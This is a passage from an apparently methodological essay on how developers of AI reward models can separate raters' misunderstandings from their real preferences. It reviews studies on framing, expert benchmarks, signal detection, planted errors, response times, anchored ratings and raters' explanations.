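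Balanced information is another safeguard. In the light bulb experiment, half of those who learned about the savings also read that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up. They had less reason to think the researchers were promoting fluorescent bulbs, yet their average willingness to pay rose by $2.14. The effect was $0.35 larger for those who read only about the savings, with a standard error of $0.56. The small difference is reassuring but not conclusive, because the data are compatible with a difference of up to about $1.45. For the tax answers, a balanced note might add that B leaves the user to look up an income limit. The developer would still have to decide which flaws to mention and how much space to give each.

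A developer can also test for persuasion directly. Raters who pointed out the error unprompted and still chose A already know what the note says. If many of them switch after reading it, its effect doesn't come only from the information it gives. Goldin and Reck similarly suggest testing their instruments where there is no framing effect to remove, to see whether choices still change. The developer could also give another group a note about a trivial fault in A, such as a misspelled word. If 10% of those raters switch, criticism alone probably accounts for some of the real note's effect.

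Developers can also let raters decide which of their own labels are mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. They showed people any choices that broke a rule they had endorsed, and let them change the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were. Many people revised their choices to fit the rule. A developer could similarly ask a rater whether getting a tax rule wrong should outweigh a more decisive tone, and later show her any label that conflicts with her answer. If she changes the label, that is stronger evidence of a mistake than if she had changed it after the developer told her what mattered. She may still feel pressure to be consistent, though, and a rule she endorses in general may not be what she wants in a particular case.

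These methods assume that the rater already had a preference, which the explanation uncovers. On matters such as tone or cultural fit, she may instead form one while reading it. The developer can check for this by writing two notes with the same facts in a different order, one opening with the penalty and the other with how rarely anyone has to pay it. Suppose 25% of raters choose A after the first note and 45% after the second. If everyone who chooses A after the first note would also choose it after the second, then 25% choose A either way, 55% choose B either way, and 20% change their choice depending on which fact comes first. Informed support for A is then between 25% and 45%, as long as the raters who choose consistently have understood the facts.

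Whether the remaining 20% have a hidden preference is partly a philosophical question. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks such people have no preference worth counting can use only the consistent group, where A's support is 25/80, or 31%. A developer who takes that view should also not count those raters as mistaken or divided in their values.

### Experts as stand-ins for informed raters

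Some researchers study people who already understand the choice instead of explaining it to them. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) compared national-brand headache remedies with store brands that had the same active ingredient and form. The store brands cost 40% as much per pill on average. The study combined American households' purchases from 2004 to 2011 with surveys of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge. National brands made up 26% of the average household's headache remedies but only 9% of those bought by households whose main shopper was a pharmacist.

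Knowledge seems to explain much of this gap. Pharmacists identified the active ingredients of well-known brands 89% of the time, compared with 59% for the average respondent. Shoppers who knew every ingredient were 19 percentage points more likely to buy a store brand than those who knew none, after adjusting for income, other demographics and where and when people shopped. Nurses also bought more store brands than lawyers, who have more schooling but less medical knowledge. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and considered store brands just as safe, occupation made little difference. That last result is a little weaker than it looks, because believing that store brands are just as safe is already close to choosing them.

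Bronnenberg and colleagues use experts' purchases to estimate what other shoppers would buy if they were fully informed. This assumes that both groups would get the same true benefit from each product. To make the assumption plausible, the researchers compared products that matched on every recorded feature except brand and package size. They also showed that informed shoppers had similar tastes to other shoppers in features such as tablets or caplets. If pharmacists and doctors differ from other shoppers, the researchers expect them to care more about the quality of medicine. That should make them buy more national brands if those are better, so the study would understate how many other shoppers are mistaken.

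For the tax answers, the same difference in tastes would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose 5% of accountants choose the confident, flawed answer, compared with 60% of other raters. Accountants know the rule, but they may also have learned through their work to dislike even small errors. Some of the 55-point gap would then be a value difference, and using accountants as the benchmark would overstate the misunderstanding. Experts also know which facts matter and how to weigh them, so a note about one rule may not reproduce the full effect of their expertise.

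Knowledge can also change how much someone benefits. A branded painkiller may relieve pain better because the patient believes in it, and telling her that the cheaper pill is identical could take that benefit away. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't account for such placebo effects. Similarly, a confident chatbot answer could comfort a worried user until she learns that nobody is sure it's right.

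Expertise also has to match the question. Knowing about headache remedies didn't predict buying store-brand salt or sugar, but chefs bought store brands for 77% of such staples, compared with 60% for the average shopper. Averaged across the 241 kinds of food and drink in the study, being a chef made people only about 2% less likely to buy a national brand. In most of those categories, even experts would pay more for a brand, which suggests that taste matters more there and misinformation less.

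### Simulating an informed public

Political scientists have the same problem when survey respondents know little about the policies they are judging. Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* discusses a demanding standard from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, under which people's interests are what they would prefer with perfect information, including the hindsight of having lived with the results of each choice. For a rater, this would mean knowing how it feels to follow the confident tax answer and then receive the penalty, which a short note cannot teach.

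Althaus's 1990s article *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* uses a simulation to approximate informed opinion. A statistical model estimates how opinions vary with political knowledge among people with similar backgrounds, then predicts what each respondent would say if she had the highest level of knowledge but kept her other characteristics. Using policy questions from American surveys in 1988 and 1992, Althaus found that low and uneven knowledge often made polls misrepresent the mix of views in society.

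The method adjusts for the fact that the best-informed people are not a cross-section of the public. Suppose half the raters own a business and half are employees. On a tax quiz, 80% of the owners score well but only 20% of the employees do. Among the high scorers, 40% of owners and 10% of employees choose the confident answer. A poll of high scorers would find 34% support for that answer, since four-fifths of them are owners. The method instead applies the rate among each group's high scorers to the whole group, which gives 25%.

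This adjustment works only if uninformed employees would agree with informed ones if they learned the same rules. But some employees may have learned about tax because they care more than others about getting it right. The rest might learn the same rules and still prefer a decisive answer. Adjusting for age, income and occupation doesn't solve this if the survey didn't record the relevant difference. The simulation has no data on the same person before and after learning, so it can't be used to test the assumption.

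In a deliberative poll, researchers observe how people's answers change. Participants typically receive balanced briefing material, discuss it with one another, question experts, and then answer the survey again. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and Collective Preferences*, compared this method with the simulation on the same respondents. Both methods showed that awareness strongly affected individuals' preferences across a range of policies, although changes in opposite directions tended to cancel out. The agreement is useful because the methods have different weaknesses. Researchers using a simulation can mistake the values of well-informed people for the effects of information, while participants in a deliberative poll can change their minds because of social pressure or a persuasive speaker.

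## Testing understanding on questions with a known answer

A developer can also measure understanding without teaching raters anything, by asking a question whose answer doesn't depend on what they want. "Does the law allow the deduction in answer A?" has one right answer, whether a rater likes decisive or cautious advice. The 60 raters in World 1 would wrongly say yes, while the 60 in World 2 would correctly say no and still prefer A.

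One reply isn't enough, because a rater may guess, and a rater who finds fault with everything will be right about A by accident. The developer needs a set of answers, some with an error and some without, to calculate each rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of flawed answers in which the rater reports an error, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers in which she reports one.

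### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, turns these two rates into separate measures of ability and caution. It assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of how wrong it is. The impressions from flawed answers and from sound answers each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is higher for flawed answers. The rater reports an error whenever her impression exceeds her threshold.

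Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages. The criterion c is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means she reports errors readily.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84.

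| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct if half the answers are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Second rater | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.64 | −0.82 | 72.5% |

The two raters are almost equally good at telling flawed answers from sound ones. The percentage of correct replies would hide this, because the second rater scores lower for preferring false alarms to misses.

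That preference may reflect her values. If half the answers contain errors, her threshold is about right for someone who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. But it would also be about right for someone who thinks both are equally bad and believes four in five answers contain errors. Telling raters the true proportion would help rule out the second explanation.

Low sensitivity can also shift the criterion. Another rater might also think misses are four times as bad as false alarms but have a d′ of only 0.8. Because her impressions are so unreliable, her best policy is to report errors in 98% of flawed answers and 91% of sound ones. She looks far more suspicious than the second rater, although their values are the same.

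### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found that pneumonia diagnosis rates varied widely among radiologists reading chest X-rays in the US veterans' health system, from 8.9% at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 12.3% at the 90th. Researchers had usually attributed such gaps to preferences, meaning that some doctors worry more about missing a case.

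The design relies on patients being assigned to radiologists roughly at random, so that each radiologist sees about the same share of true cases. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds. A miss was a patient who left without a diagnosis and soon turned out to have pneumonia. Miss rates ranged from 0.2% at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th.

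The same check works for raters. A rater with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50 has a d′ of 0.52. She reports more errors overall than the first rater in the table but catches fewer of the real ones. Changing either rater's threshold could not reproduce the other's hit and false-alarm rates.

To estimate skill and preferences, Chan and colleagues had to assume a particular statistical form for what radiologists learn from an X-ray. They estimated that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions, and that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false diagnosis. This leads less skilled radiologists to set lower thresholds, like the rater with a d′ of 0.8.

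### Mistakes that no preference can explain

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks what researchers can conclude without assuming such a form. The paper studies New York City judges, who decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. The city asks them to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge may mind one kind of error more than the other, and may learn things in the courtroom that nobody records.

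Rambachan proves that if every recorded characteristic of a defendant may change how much the judge minds each error, some set of preferences will fit whatever the judge does, so no pattern of decisions has to be a mistake. The same is true without any assumption limiting what detained defendants would have done if released, since the judge might have known privately that all of them would have fled.

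Two further assumptions make mistakes detectable. The first is that only some of the defendant's characteristics, such as race and age, affect the judge's preferences, while the others, such as past missed court dates, affect only the judge's estimate of risk (an exclusion restriction). The second is a limit on the unknown outcomes, which Rambachan derives from the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

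Suppose lenient judges release 90% of a group of defendants, and 9% of the group are released and fail to appear. Even if the remaining 10% would all have failed to appear, the group's overall failure rate is at most 19%. A stricter judge releases 60% of the same kind of defendants, and 6% of the group are released and fail to appear. The 40% whom this judge detains can then account for at most 13 of the 19 percentage points, so at most 32.5% of them (13/40) would have failed to appear.

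Now suppose the strict judge also releases people of the same race and age from another group, and 40% of them fail to appear. A judge who predicts risk correctly releases everyone below some risk threshold and detains everyone above it, so released defendants in one group should never have a higher average risk than detained defendants in another. Here they do, and neither a stricter threshold nor private information can explain it.

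Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who together heard 243,118 between 2008 and 2013. After a correction for multiple tests, 20% made such misrankings even if race and age could affect their preferences in any way. The figure was 24% if only race could, and 32% if race and the seriousness of the charge could. The mistakes came mainly from the extremes of predicted risk, because judges responded too little to the difference between predictably low and predictably high risks. The result depends on the exclusion restriction, so if a judge is kinder to first offenders as a matter of principle, some of these "mistakes" may be preferences.

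Developers have an advantage over Rambachan, because a specialist can check the answers a rater rejected, whereas nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose a rater approves one group of answers, 40% of which are wrong, and rejects another, 10% of which are wrong. If the groups match in tone, length and everything else she might care about, she is misjudging accuracy. This conclusion assumes that she cares about accuracy, since a rater who doesn't care makes no mistake by ignoring it.

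### Generosity towards computers

Experimenters can avoid this assumption by designing a task in which the value in question gives people no reason to choose one option over another. The classic example comes from the public-goods game. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) used a version in which four players each received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, while a token put into the common pool paid half a cent to every player, including the contributor. Contributing a token therefore cost the player half a cent and gave the other three a total of one and a half cents.

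Players who care only about money should contribute nothing, yet people usually contribute a lot at first and less as the game goes on. Economists had two explanations. Players may be kind, and become less so when others don't reciprocate, or they may not understand at first how to earn the most.

Houser and Kurzban had 20 students play in groups of four and 32 others each play with three computers. The 32 knew that their partners were computers and that they couldn't influence the computers' contributions, and they saw the computers' total before each decision. Contributing could not help them or any other player, so the researchers attributed whatever they contributed to confusion.

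| | Human partners | Computer partners |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens contributed | 52.8% | 28.6% |
| First round | 62% | 46% |
| Last round | 51% | 14% |

Dividing 28.6 by 52.8 gives 54%, so about half of what looked like generosity in the ordinary game was probably confusion. James Andreoni had also estimated about half in an earlier experiment. The agreement makes the estimate somewhat more credible because, as Houser and Kurzban explain, Andreoni's design tended to overstate confusion, while theirs tended to understate it because the incentives may be easier to see when the partners are computers.

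Their further conclusion, that falling confusion explains the entire decline over time, is less secure. It assumes that players are equally confused in both conditions. If they are, subtracting one column from the other gives a rise in kindness from 16 points in the first round to 37 in the last. This is possible, but students who saw the computers' total in advance may have worked out the game faster. In a comment on the experiment, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) withheld the information players needed to understand the game. Learning in that confused state accounted for 41% of the change in contributions over time, which they regard as a lower bound.

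Playing with computers takes away one reason to contribute, but some players may have had other reasons. Houser and Kurzban mention players who wanted to save the experimenter money or avoid looking greedy, and players who didn't believe the instructions.

A later study, *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), found that people fall into the same behavioural types when playing with computers as when playing with humans. One type is the "conditional cooperator", who gives more when others do. Economists had taken these people to be fair-minded. Shared misunderstandings could likewise produce consistent types of rater.

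### Lotteries without risk

Researchers have tested another supposed preference, people's attitudes to risk, in this way. People tend to overvalue a small chance of winning money and undervalue a large one, and the pattern reverses for losses. They also seem to give losses more weight than gains. In prospect theory, the best-known account of such choices, these patterns reflect how people feel about risk and loss.

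*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared lotteries with riskless copies called "mirrors". Participants saw, for example, 100 boxes, of which 90 held $25 each and 10 held nothing. The lottery paid the contents of one box chosen at random, while the mirror paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. A cautious person may reasonably value the lottery below $22.50, but valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is an error.

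The main experiment had 184 participants, who valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, which carry no risk. They made the same errors on the mirrors that prospect theory describes for lotteries. The pattern of over- and undervaluing was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more in lotteries also showed them more in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors, as people would if the patterns came purely from risk preferences. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference consists of mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value.

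Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment with the same title, replied that the experiment itself was confusing. Before the tasks, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about how a lottery pays and four about how a mirror pays, trying again until they were right. Three-quarters made at least one error. Among those who made none, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

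In a Data Colada post, Simonsohn explains how confusion could produce Oprea's pattern. Suppose someone picks values between $0 and $25 at random. Her average will be $12.50, which is too high for the mirror worth $2.50 and too low for the one worth $22.50. Random answers therefore resemble the pattern prospect theory predicts. They also make lottery and mirror errors correlate across people, because a careless participant is careless in both. In Oprea's experiment, 21% of participants gave incoherent values, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

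In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the result depends on using the median. Among the same error-free participants, average valuations of mirrors still departed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts on every task, and valuations of lotteries and mirrors remained strongly correlated. Oprea also argued that the questions were meant to train participants and succeeded, since errors fell sharply as participants went through them.

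Excluding people for a single error removes many who understood, because someone who gets each question right 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of getting all eight right. But Oprea's averages don't rule out careless answers, which affect the average more than the median. About three-quarters of the errors went in the direction prospect theory predicts, but this is weak evidence against carelessness because random answers would mostly go that way too.

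A better test is a plain choice, such as $2.50 for certain or a 10% chance of $25, because random answers push the result towards 50–50 and so can't create a preference. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose almost identically between lotteries and between mirrors, while Data Colada describes one by George Wu that found large differences. Mirrors clearly can produce errors that look like preferences, but it is unsettled how much of ordinary risk-taking such errors explain.

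A developer could test whether raters understand the answers by giving them someone else's goal. Raters would compare the two tax answers again, choosing for a user who wants only to pay the correct amount of tax, and would earn a bonus for choosing correctly. Their own taste for decisiveness should no longer matter. In World 1, 60% would still choose A because they can't see its error, while in World 2 nobody would. In the mixture, where 35% of raters miss the error and 25% see it but accept it, A's share would fall to 35%.

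The dispute over Oprea's experiment suggests how this test could go wrong. Raters who skim the new instructions may keep choosing according to their own preferences, and the developer would mistake their values for misunderstandings. The bonus may also make raters read more carefully than they did the first time, in which case the developer would attribute their earlier misunderstandings to values.

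### Planting a flaw in an answer

A developer can measure understanding during ordinary labelling by planting flaws. The simplest version is a control question. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) gave 86 people ten questions each to classify, plus one that checked attention and understanding of the task. They excluded the six people who failed the check, but agreement among the remaining 80 was still low (0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One easy question can catch a rater who isn't reading, but it can't measure how well she would spot a mistake about tax law.

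A fuller version would work like this:

1. Tax specialists check a set of answers and keep those that are correct.
2. They make a copy of each answer and put one error into it, of a kind that language models really make.
3. Each rater sees either the original or the flawed copy, mixed in with ordinary comparisons.
4. After choosing the better answer, she says whether either answer contains a false statement about tax law.
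5. The developer calculates her d′ for that kind of error.

Step 4 is necessary because a rater who notices the flaw may still choose the flawed answer. The developer could instead show the original beside its flawed copy, since hardly anyone would prefer a wrong figure when nothing else differs. In theory, this removes the influence of the criterion, and both raters in the first table would pick the sound version about 88% of the time. But a single difference between two texts is easy to spot, so the score would overstate what raters notice in normal work.

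Scores for individual raters are imprecise. If a rater's true rates of flagging flawed and sound answers are 0.80 and 0.20, a test with 20 answers of each kind estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.45. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 takes about 100 answers of each kind. Most developers would do better to score groups of raters, or to use the test to find out which kinds of error raters miss.

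The score then helps to interpret real comparisons on the same subject. Return to the tax answers, where 60% of raters choose A. Suppose that everyone who misses the error chooses A. The developer can check this by having other raters compare B with a corrected version of A. If a fraction h of raters notice the error, and a fraction a of those accept it and choose A anyway, then

A's share = (1 − h) + h × a

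| Share who notice the error (h) | Share of those who choose A anyway (a) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0% (World 1) |
| 50% | 20% |
| 65% | 38% (the mixture) |
| 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 60% (World 2) |

The labels are the same in every row, so the planted flaws supply all the information that separates World 1 from World 2.

The developer can also use how often a rater notices such errors to interpret that rater's individual labels. Suppose two raters both chose A, and one notices 90% of such errors while the other notices 30%. If each would accept a noticed error 38% of the time, the chance that the rater chose A because they missed the error is about 22% for the first and 86% for the second. The first rater's label is therefore fairly good evidence of a preference for decisiveness, while the second's is hardly evidence at all.

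The test doesn't show what the raters who missed the error would have wanted if they had noticed it. In the mixture, 38% of those who notice the error accept it, but all 35 who miss it would have rejected A if they had noticed. Applying the 38% to everyone would overstate informed support for A, which is 25%.

### Checking the two assumptions

Everything in the table depends on h, which the developer measured using deliberately planted errors. If these are easier to notice than real errors, the developer may find that 80% of raters notice them when only 40% noticed the error in A. World 1 then looks like a population in which half of the informed raters don't mind the mistake.

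The developer can check whether scores on planted errors reflect the ability to catch real ones. Specialists search ordinary model answers for real errors, and the developer compares each rater's hit rate on these with their hit rate on planted errors. If the best quarter of raters on planted errors catch 70% of the real ones and the worst quarter catch 20%, the score is useful for ranking raters. If the figures are 48% and 45%, the score measures something else, perhaps a knack for spotting edited text. The overall hit rates have to match as well as the rankings, because h is a level. This comparison still somewhat overstates raters' ability, since it leaves out errors that the specialists also missed.

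The check has to cover each kind of error separately, because a rater who catches every arithmetic mistake may know nothing about income limits. If half the test answers contain errors but only one in twenty ordinary answers does, raters may also learn to be suspicious during the test and relax afterwards.

The second assumption is that the test item contains no value judgement, which is not true of some items that look factual. A developer who planted "1963" as a wrong date for Malaysia's independence would mark down raters who accepted it because Malaysia was formed that year. Kraus and Kroll distinguish content that anyone can observe, such as a word count, from content that people judge by their own beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. Known-answer items should test the first kind, or at least matters that a rulebook settles.

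Stricter definitions can't turn a question of judgment into one with a known answer. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of researchers who defined television violence so rigidly that their coders agreed closely but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series. A rater marked wrong for rejecting that classification would have been using good judgment.

The wording of a question can also make raters' answers depend on their values. Raters have to judge how much an error matters to answer "Does this answer contain a serious error?", but not to answer "Does this answer state a rule that isn't in the tax code?" To check an item, the developer can show the flaw and the relevant rule to people who know the subject. If some of them still deny the statement is false, the item belongs with the ordinary comparisons.

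Values can affect the score even on factual items, because a rater who cares little about accuracy may get a low d′ on rules she knows. Paying a random half of raters for each correct reply would show how much of the problem is effort. If a group's d′ rises from 0.5 to 1.6 with payment, most of its low score came from lack of effort. If it stays at 0.5, its raters probably don't know the rules.

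## Response times, anchored ratings and stated reasons

Repeated labels on one comparison reveal at most the product of attention (β) and value gap (Δ), so a developer needs a second measurement to tell a small gap from a large one that raters barely notice. Test answers take specialists time to prepare, but a labelling interface can collect other evidence with each choice, such as how long the rater took, how she rates each answer on a fixed scale, or the reason she gives.

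### What response times reveal

People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) builds a theorem on this regularity. In its model, a rater picks whichever answer, A or B, has the higher utility for her at that moment, and the larger the difference, the sooner she picks. The theorem assumes almost nothing about how these differences vary between occasions or raters. If A has received at least as many labels as B by every cut-off time, then A's average utility is at least as high as B's.

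This works because the labels that arrive by a given time come from the differences above a certain size. If A never has fewer labels than B at any time, then differences above any given size favour A at least as often as B, so the average difference cannot favour B.

Here are two sets of 100 labels, both with a 60–40 split:

| | After 20 seconds | After 40 seconds | After 60 seconds | In total |
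|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 15 A, 5 B | 35 A, 15 B | 50 A, 28 B | 60 A, 40 B |
| Second set | 5 A, 25 B | 20 A, 35 B | 45 A, 39 B | 60 A, 40 B |

If A also leads at all the times in between, the first set reveals a preference for A. The theorem is inconclusive for the second set, where B may well be better. For example, if 60 raters prefer A by 1 and 40 prefer B by 3, B is better by 0.6 on average. Bradley–Terry would put A ahead in both sets because it assumes that the random part of utility is symmetric. When that assumption is true, the better answer always passes the timing test, so a developer who trusts Bradley–Terry can run the test without losing any valid conclusions.

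Response times can also show whether a close split comes from a small gap between two answers or from noisy choices. Suppose answer C beats A 75% of the time and beats B only 60% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, C's lead over B is smaller, so B ranks above A. A second theorem by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues keeps the symmetry assumption but allows noise to differ between pairs. For a winner with share p, the developer finds the response time within which a fraction (1 − p)/p of the winner's labels arrived. This fraction is one-third for C against A and two-thirds for C against B. With symmetric noise, a label that arrives at exactly this time comes from a felt difference of twice the average gap, so a shorter time means a larger gap. If the times are 30 seconds against A and 20 seconds against B, C's lead over B is larger and A ranks above B, because the split between C and B was closer only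 due to noisier choices.

### Haste and poor visibility

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a more specific model from psychology, called drift diffusion. Evidence builds up at a rate equal to the value gap, with random jolts, until it reaches one of two boundaries at a distance a from the start. A cautious rater has distant boundaries, and a hasty one has close boundaries. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then

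log odds of choosing A = 2a × gap

average choice / average time = gap / a

The first equation has the same form as Xing's, with 2a in place of the attention multiplier. The second lets a developer solve for both unknowns. A 60–40 split has an average choice of 0.2. If the average time is 0.25 in the model's units, a is about 0.5 and the gap about 0.4. If the average time is 4, a is about 2 and the gap about 0.1. The same split therefore corresponds to a gap four times as large when raters hurry.

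Times are also useful when nearly everyone agrees. With a = 1, doubling the gap from 2 to 4 raises the winner's share only from 98.2% to 99.97% but cuts the average time almost in half. Sawarni and colleagues proved that for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with reward size, while their method avoids this growth. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same psychological model for raters unlike those in the training data. It proves that A-or-B labels alone do not always let a reward model adapt to such raters from examples of their choices, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

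Both papers equate the rate at which evidence builds up with the value gap, which seriously limits their use for finding misunderstandings. If a rater knows little tax law, evidence of a hidden error builds up slowly, however much she would mind the error. A value gap of 1 that she sees at a tenth of its strength produces the same split of choices and the same response times as a gap of 0.1 that she sees clearly. Response times can therefore correct for haste, but they can't distinguish a rater who lacks the knowledge to see an error from one who doesn't much mind it.

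The best direct evidence comes from Xing's reanalysis of the experiment with tilted bars. A single label carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. The average response time was 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

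Response time is far more informative than the label here, but 0.035 bits is still very little, since four possible gap sizes can carry up to two bits. A developer would therefore have to average over many labels. Xing thinks response time is what a developer needs to tell a near-tie from a large gap that raters fail to see. The bar task doesn't test this, because small gaps between angles are also hard to see. A test would need large gaps that are hard to see, like the tax error.

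The experiment also tracked people's eye movements. Each extra second spent looking at a bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as large as the increase from moving the bar one step closer to the target. Xing compares this to a default, but notes that people may also look longer at the option they are already leaning towards.

### Quick and mistaken

A rater who overlooks a flaw may answer quickly and confidently. Suppose that in World 1, the 60 raters who miss the tax error choose A after 20 seconds, while the other 40 look up the rule and choose B after a minute. A leads at every cut-off, so the first theorem reveals a preference for A. This is correct for the utilities the raters felt at the time, but all 100 would prefer B if they understood both answers. World 2 could produce the same times if people who want a decisive answer tend to decide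 quickly.

Platforms that pay per label give raters an incentive to be fast, which can also reverse the usual link between speed and accuracy. According to *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), quicker choices were more accurate in experiments under normal conditions, but slower choices were more accurate when people had an incentive to be fast.

Text adds a further problem because most of the recorded time may be spent reading. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing times only within similar groups, such as one rater's labels or texts of similar complexity. It uses only the order of the times, treating a rater's faster choices as stronger preferences. In tests with simulated response times, it matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. The experiments with language models used agreement between annotators instead of response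 times, so the method still needs to be tested on real raters' times.

Developers can also use response times in a simpler way that requires weaker assumptions. If two answers contain 600 words and a rater chooses after 15 seconds, she can't have read both carefully. The developer can discard that label or ask again without inferring anything about her values.

### Ratings against fixed thresholds

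Comparisons also say nothing about whether both answers are good or both are bad. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show how ratings against a fixed standard supply this and help to measure disagreement. They assume that each answer's utility follows a bell curve with a mean r and a spread s. The probability of choosing A is then

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

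where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Adding the same number to every mean changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every mean and spread by the same number. A 60–40 split fits a gap of 0.36 between the means if both spreads are 1, and a gap of 3.6 if both are 10.

Two absolute questions about each answer remove this freedom. Suppose raters say whether an answer is at least acceptable, which the developer places at 0 on the scale, and whether it is good, which the developer places at 1. If z₁ and z₂ are the positions on the bell curve that correspond to the two shares of "yes", then

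s = 1 / (z₁ − z₂) and r = s × z₁

| | At least acceptable | Good | Mean r | Spread s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Answer B | 84% | 16% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A comparison between these answers would split 50–50. The ratings show that raters mostly find B middling but disagree sharply about A.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models with such thresholds on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. With MultiPref and a small Llama model, one version reached 80.4% accuracy on the RewardBench test, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, but scored slightly lower on a second benchmark (58.2% against 59.3%). The threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, not from human raters, so some of the improvement may come from information about answer quality already captured in those models.

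The calculation also assumes a bell curve. Two percentages always produce a mean and a spread, even if raters form two separate camps. A third threshold would let the developer check this assumption. Raters must also agree on what "acceptable" means. Otherwise, a strict rater and a lenient one will add to an answer's spread even if they see the answer the same way.

Even a perfect measure of spread cannot show why raters disagree, because 60 raters could call answer A good and 40 could call it unacceptable in either World 1 or World 2. If all 100 raters missed the error, the spread would be small and the mean high, so their misunderstanding would look like consensus.

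### Reasons that raters later reject

Raters can also explain their choices and review the explanations later. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for natural language inference, where annotators decide whether one statement makes another true, false or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and justified each label in a sentence, writing 1,933 explanations in total. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who wrote it, for a total of 7,732 judgements. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

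Mistakes accounted for all of the apparent disagreement on one item. Four annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One answered "true", and another answered "false" because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars. Both later rejected their own explanations. The other two answered "neither" because the text gives no maximum price, and they later stood by that answer.

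Overall, however, annotators still accepted 89% of their own explanations, and the procedure marked 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) as errors. Removing the rejected explanations raised agreement beyond chance from 0.35 to 0.50. The remaining items still had 1.5 labels each on average, which is good evidence that many differences remain after annotators reconsider their answers. Agreement reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, but that filter favours popular readings by design.

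The test depends heavily on how self-critical people are. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalysed the data and found that the chance of rejecting one's own explanation varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items. Its estimates imply that a fairly lenient annotator would reject about 2% of her explanations and a fairly strict one about 21%, though four annotators are too few to make these figures precise. On ambiguous items, annotators disagreed with the majority more often but were less likely to reject their own explanations. This is consistent with their having coherent readings of their own, but a shared rule of thumb or a difference in expertise could produce similar patterns.

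No published dataset seems to apply this second round to preference pairs. With the tax answers, a rater in World 1 might write that she chose A because it is accurate. A month later, she might read another rater's explanation that the law doesn't allow the deduction in A, and withdraw her own. A rater in World 2 might write that she wanted a clear instruction, and stand by that after reading the same explanation. The second round works like a note about the error, except that other raters write it. It fails if none of them noticed the error, and a rater may also defer to a colleague who merely sounds knowledgeable.

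### Reasons invented after the choice

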